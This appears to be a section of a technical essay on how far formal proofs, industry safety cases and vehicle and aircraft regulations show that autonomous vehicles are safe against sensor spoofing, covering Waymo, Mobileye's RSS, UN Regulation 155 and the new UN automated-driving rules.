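1. Which property does the claim state? "Never hits a stationary obstacle", "meets its specification" and "crashes less often than human drivers" need different evidence.
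2. Which model does it use? A theorem about one lane and one obstacle does not cover a junction. The model's tests, domains and precondition show what it assumes about brakes, roads and other drivers.
3. Which sensors may report false values, and by how much? If the answer is "none", the claim does not concern spoofing. If it is a number, someone has to justify that number for the actual sensors.
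4. Which code did someone check? It may be the whole driving software, a small monitor, or only a model of the software. The version matters too.
5. What happens outside the model? The vehicle needs a fallback, and the fallback may depend on the sensor that has just failed.

An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. If the verified property is only that the software meets its specification, and the specification doesn't cover false sensor readings, the verification doesn't show that the vehicle is safe against them.

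For the small robot with the VeriPhy sandbox, the five answers are no collision with an obstacle, motion along a straight line, no false distance readings, the sandbox but not the sensor driver, and best effort. Because the third answer excludes false readings, the claim does not cover spoofing, however strong the other answers are.

### What companies publish about their vehicles

Robotaxi operators usually argue for safety with a safety case, a structured document that supports each claim with arguments and evidence. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. According to EVMagz, the auditors examined the processes for developing and maintaining the safety case, including policy documents and operational management.

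Such an audit can reveal that a company skips its own reviews or ignores its own evidence. But it supports only the claim that the company follows good practice, which a company can do without having a theorem about its cars. The audit alone doesn't reveal whether the safety case considers a spoofed lidar, or how large an error it allows.

Waymo also reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June 2026, and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries as a result. It counts 5 injury crashes with pedestrians, against 66 predicted by its benchmark, and 10 between vehicles at intersections, against 262. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 57 against 102. These figures describe how the whole vehicle performs on real roads, which no hybrid-program proof does. They reflect spoofing only to the extent that someone attacked the cars this way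 during those miles.

A web search for Waymo's safety case, independent audits, cybersecurity and sensor spoofing returned no machine-checked proof about its vehicles. Such a proof may still exist, since one search can miss a document and a company can keep a proof private. The search did not cover Zoox, Aurora, Tesla or Mobileye.

For Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, the mathematics of one published rule allows a partial answer. In 2017 the company introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. One of them sets the minimum gap to the car ahead. In the notation of the highway proof, with `ε` as the response time of the car behind, the gap must exceed

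`v_f·ε + Aε²/2 + (v_f + Aε)²/2b - v_l²/2B`

Multiplying out the square gives the same condition that Loos and colleagues had already proved safe in KeYmaera. Their public, machine-checked proof therefore covers this formula on a straight lane, but not the other RSS rules or Mobileye's software.

Like the highway proof, the formula therefore assumes that reported speeds are correct. With the false leader speed from that example, the result is negative, so the rule permits any gap. A vehicle that follows the rule perfectly can still crash because of a false reading, though Mobileye may handle such readings elsewhere in its systems.

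With driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, the driver is usually the fallback. This helps against spoofing because a laser that erases a pedestrian from lidar data does not hide the pedestrian from the driver. But the driver has to be watching, and at 20 m/s, a driver who needs 1.5 s to notice and react covers 30 m before the brakes engage. A safety claim about such a system should therefore state how much time it allows the driver to notice and react.

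| Evidence | What it supports | Does it include spoofed readings? | Public machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's audited safety case | good practice in building the argument | the audit alone does not show this | one search found none |
| Waymo's driving record | crash rates in ordinary service | only if attacks occurred | does not apply |
| RSS rule for the gap ahead | two cars in one lane do not collide | no | yes, for the same formula, but not for Mobileye's software |

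### What vehicle cybersecurity rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It covers cars, trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit, so it applies to cars with driver assistance. Before the approval authority approves a vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks from a list of threats, implement proportionate mitigations, and test them. The authority checks the documents and tests sample vehicles, focusing on high risks. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its mitigations still work.

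Several threats on the list correspond to attacks in a hybrid program:

| Threat in Regulation 155 | How a model would represent it | Mitigation listed |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite or vehicle-to-vehicle messages | an arbitrary value for a position or for another car's speed | verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Many invented vehicles | several false obstacles | store cryptographic keys securely |
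| Interference with sensors or short-range radio | an arbitrary value for the reading | apply security controls to systems with remote access |
| Falsified driving data, such as speed | an arbitrary value for the speed | control access; comparing different sources may also help |
| Flooding of the internal bus | a longer control period | detect the attack and recover from it |

The list also includes a magnet that falsifies a sensor at the gearbox, so the regulation covers spoofing, but some of the listed mitigations do little against it. Checking a message's authenticity confirms who sent it, but not whether its content is true. If an attacker has spoofed another car's satellite receiver, that car sends a false position with a valid signature. A lidar echo has no signature to check, and controlling remote access does not stop a laser at the roadside.

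If a listed mitigation is not sufficient, the regulation requires the manufacturer to find another appropriate one. However, it sets no maximum sensor error and does not require proof that the vehicle stays safe when errors are below such a limit. Two manufacturers could both comply even if one's vehicle tolerates an error of 10 cm and the other's tolerates 3 m.

ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard for organising this work, from threat analysis to handling new vulnerabilities. Regulation 155 mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of the expertise that an authority's staff should have. The standard specifies a process and does not require a proof of safety under false sensor input.

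### The new rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which will probably include the EU members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, may turn into national law.

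The binding regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) sent countries the draft, provisionally numbered 185. The UN will consider it adopted unless more than a fifth of participating countries object within six months, so it can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, NHTSA requested public comments on the template in January (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Inside Global Tech noted in May that the country had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving.

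Both sets of rules require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) lists the main duties: an audited safety management system, credible test environments, evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitoring after deployment. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Neither these reports nor the summary by Inside Global Tech mentions a requirement for a machine-checked proof. The rules do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

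A careful human driver would see a pedestrian whom a laser has erased from a car's lidar data, so a car that hits this pedestrian has done worse than the human, even if its software worked as designed. However, authorities will check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and the parties could disagree about whether a roadside laser is one of them. Published experiments make it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable.

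Reporting rules may also miss sensor spoofing. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. Under that wording alone, a manufacturer might conclude that it need not report a laser aimed at a lidar, because the laser leaves every control unit intact.

A dL theorem would still fit well into a safety case. Suppose the claim is that the car stops before any stationary obstacle if its distance reading is wrong by at most 2 m. The theorem is evidence that the guard is sufficient, brake tests support the assumed deceleration, and attacks staged on the complete car support the 2 m bound. An auditor could examine each piece of evidence separately and would know which one to question after an accident.

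### Aircraft standards on security and formal methods

DO-326A, published in Europe as ED-202A, describes how aircraft developers should assess and treat security risks as part of certification. Like the automotive standard, it sets out a process, but it does not require a theorem about how the aircraft moves when its sensors are wrong.

DO-333 supplements DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and explains how a developer may use formal methods as certification evidence, sometimes in place of tests. The developer must justify the assumptions behind each analysis, so if a proof assumes that a sensor attack is bounded, the developer would have to justify the bound.

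Using formal methods is optional, and the proof only has to show that the software meets its requirements. If the requirements assume that the measured angle of attack is correct, software proven to meet them can still push the nose down because of a false reading. The 737 MAX shows why someone has to examine the requirements as well as the code.

None of the rules considered here, for cars or aircraft, is known to demand a proof of safety under false sensor input:

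| Rule | Status in 2026 | Main evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | in force | risk assessment, mitigations and tests |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | published standard | a documented engineering process |
| UN Regulation on automated driving | open to objections until late January 2027 | safety case, audits, tests and monitoring |
| Global Technical Regulation | adopted as a non-binding template | safety case, tests and monitoring |
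| DO-326A / ED-202A | published standard | a security risk process |
| DO-333 | published supplement | formal analysis, if the developer chooses it |

### The parts that the proofs leave out

The hybrid programs discussed so far start with a few numbers, such as a speed and a distance. Most of the software in a deployed vehicle exists to produce those numbers.

Proving that the neural networks behind a camera find every pedestrian would require a formula for the images that contain one, and nobody has such a formula. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels also contains about 6.2 million numbers, far too many for the arithmetic solver. A modeller can replace the network with an assumption, for example that it finds every obstacle within 100 m and measures the distance to within 2 m. The theorem then holds for any network that meets the assumption, but only tests can support the claim that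 a particular network does. Some newer systems use one network to turn images directly into steering commands. These systems may have no distance variable, which the modeller would need to represent a spoofed measurement or bound its error.

Sensor fusion is easier to write as equations, but the resulting models are still too large. A filter that tracks position, speed and acceleration in two dimensions has six estimates and 21 numbers that describe their uncertainty. The one-obstacle car model has only a handful of variables, and each extra one can slow the solver down sharply. The software must also decide which new measurement belongs to which known object, and a wrong match can assign a cyclist's speed to a parked car. Ten measurements can be paired with ten objects in more than 3.6 million ways.

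The accuracy of localisation depends on the surroundings. A car that matches its lidar scan to a map may locate itself to within centimetres in one street, but in the next it may mistake one row of pillars for an identical one. Its position error can then instantly jump by the distance between the rows. A theorem can cover such an error only if someone can bound it on every permitted road.

A hybrid program would treat the map as a constant, but roadworks can change a lane overnight and leave the map out of date. A digital signature shows that the map is the one the company sent, not that it still matches the road. Ghazanfari and colleagues list corrupted data about obstacles, routes and landing sites among the threats to air taxis. The defences they list include records of where the data came from and onboard consistency checks.

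A proof also applies to one version of a system, and deployed systems change often. In January 2026, Waymo asked a California regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan in connection with a new vehicle platform and a larger service area (*Advice Letter Summary Form*, 2026). The car theorem uses symbols for braking and reaction time, so it remains true for a new vehicle, but the values substituted for those symbols must change. If the guaranteed braking falls from 6 to 5 m/s², the guard at 20 m/s requires 42.8 m instead of 36.0 m. If a software update keeps the old braking value, the car is unsafe even though the proof is still valid.

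Remote assistance adds people to the system. Waymo's safety chief confirmed to a US Senate committee that remote workers sometimes help the company's cars, and lawmakers raised cybersecurity concerns, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026). EVMagz reports that these workers provide context while the driving software keeps control of the vehicle.

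A hybrid program can represent a remote worker's advice with an arbitrary assignment. If the decision check still applies to every command, no advice can make the car violate the guard. But a car often needs help because it has stopped for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, so the worker must be able to tell it that the obstacle does not count. The worker then acts as another sensor, and a mistaken worker or a forged message has the same effect as a false distance. The worker may also be looking at images from the sensor that someone is spoofing. Regulators are still working on remote operation, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that a UN working group has considered amendments to Regulation 155 that concern it.

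A vehicle can also encounter a situation the model doesn't cover even when its sensor readings are correct. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its driverless cars because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A decision check based on the one-obstacle model would have stopped the car only if someone had defined deep water as an obstacle.

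### Whether redundancy, detection and testing are enough

An operator could reasonably argue that it does not need these proofs. An attacker who fools one sensor still has to get the error past the other sensors, the tracking software and the planner. Zhang and colleagues stress that an attack that succeeds against one component does not necessarily harm the vehicle. Detectors catch many crude attacks, and staged tests can reveal weaknesses in the complete system. Waymo's record suggests that this approach has made ordinary driving safer. The proofs cover simplified cars and omit most of the software.

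For ordinary driving, this argument is convincing. A record of 270 million miles is better evidence of a low crash rate than a theorem about one car and one obstacle. It also reaches the lower end of the range that Kalra and colleagues considered necessary, which is hundreds of millions of miles.

The same record provides very little evidence about safety against spoofing. Suppose nobody attacked a Waymo car during those miles, so spoofing caused no crashes. A standard statistical rule then puts the rate of such crashes below one per 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. But that rate is the frequency of attacks multiplied by the fraction that cause a crash. With no attacks, the miles provide no information about that fraction, and attackers could raise the frequency at any time.

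Staged attacks are much more informative. If a car survives 300 independent attempts of one kind without a crash, the same rule puts the chance of a crash below 1% per attempt. This figure applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker can try another angle, wait for rain, or buy a stronger laser.

The layers of software can also help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues trace how a false car in the lidar data might cause hard braking. Placing it within 5 m in front of the victim is difficult with modern lidars, but the attacker can instead create a moving object farther away. The tracker accepts it, the prediction software extends its path into the victim's lane, and the planner brakes for a collision that will never happen. If the attack fails for a moment, the tracker can fill the gap, just as it does when a real pedestrian briefly disappears from the sensor data.

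Zhang and colleagues identified 12 such overlooked routes and tested several in proof-of-concept experiments. They drew their diagrams by hand and did not intend them as formal verification, so the diagrams may miss routes or include some that would not work on a particular car. The diagrams can guide testing, but they don't estimate how often a car would crash.

A proof is most useful for the small parts that limit the damage, such as the vote between sensors, the guard and the fallback. These have few variables, change less often than the neural networks, and work the same way however the false value got in. The theorem assumes either a sensor the attacker has not reached or an error that stays below a known limit, and redundancy and detection still have to make that assumption true. An operator who relies on redundancy and detection without a proof needs the same limit, because otherwise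 nobody can tell whether the car leaves enough room to stop.
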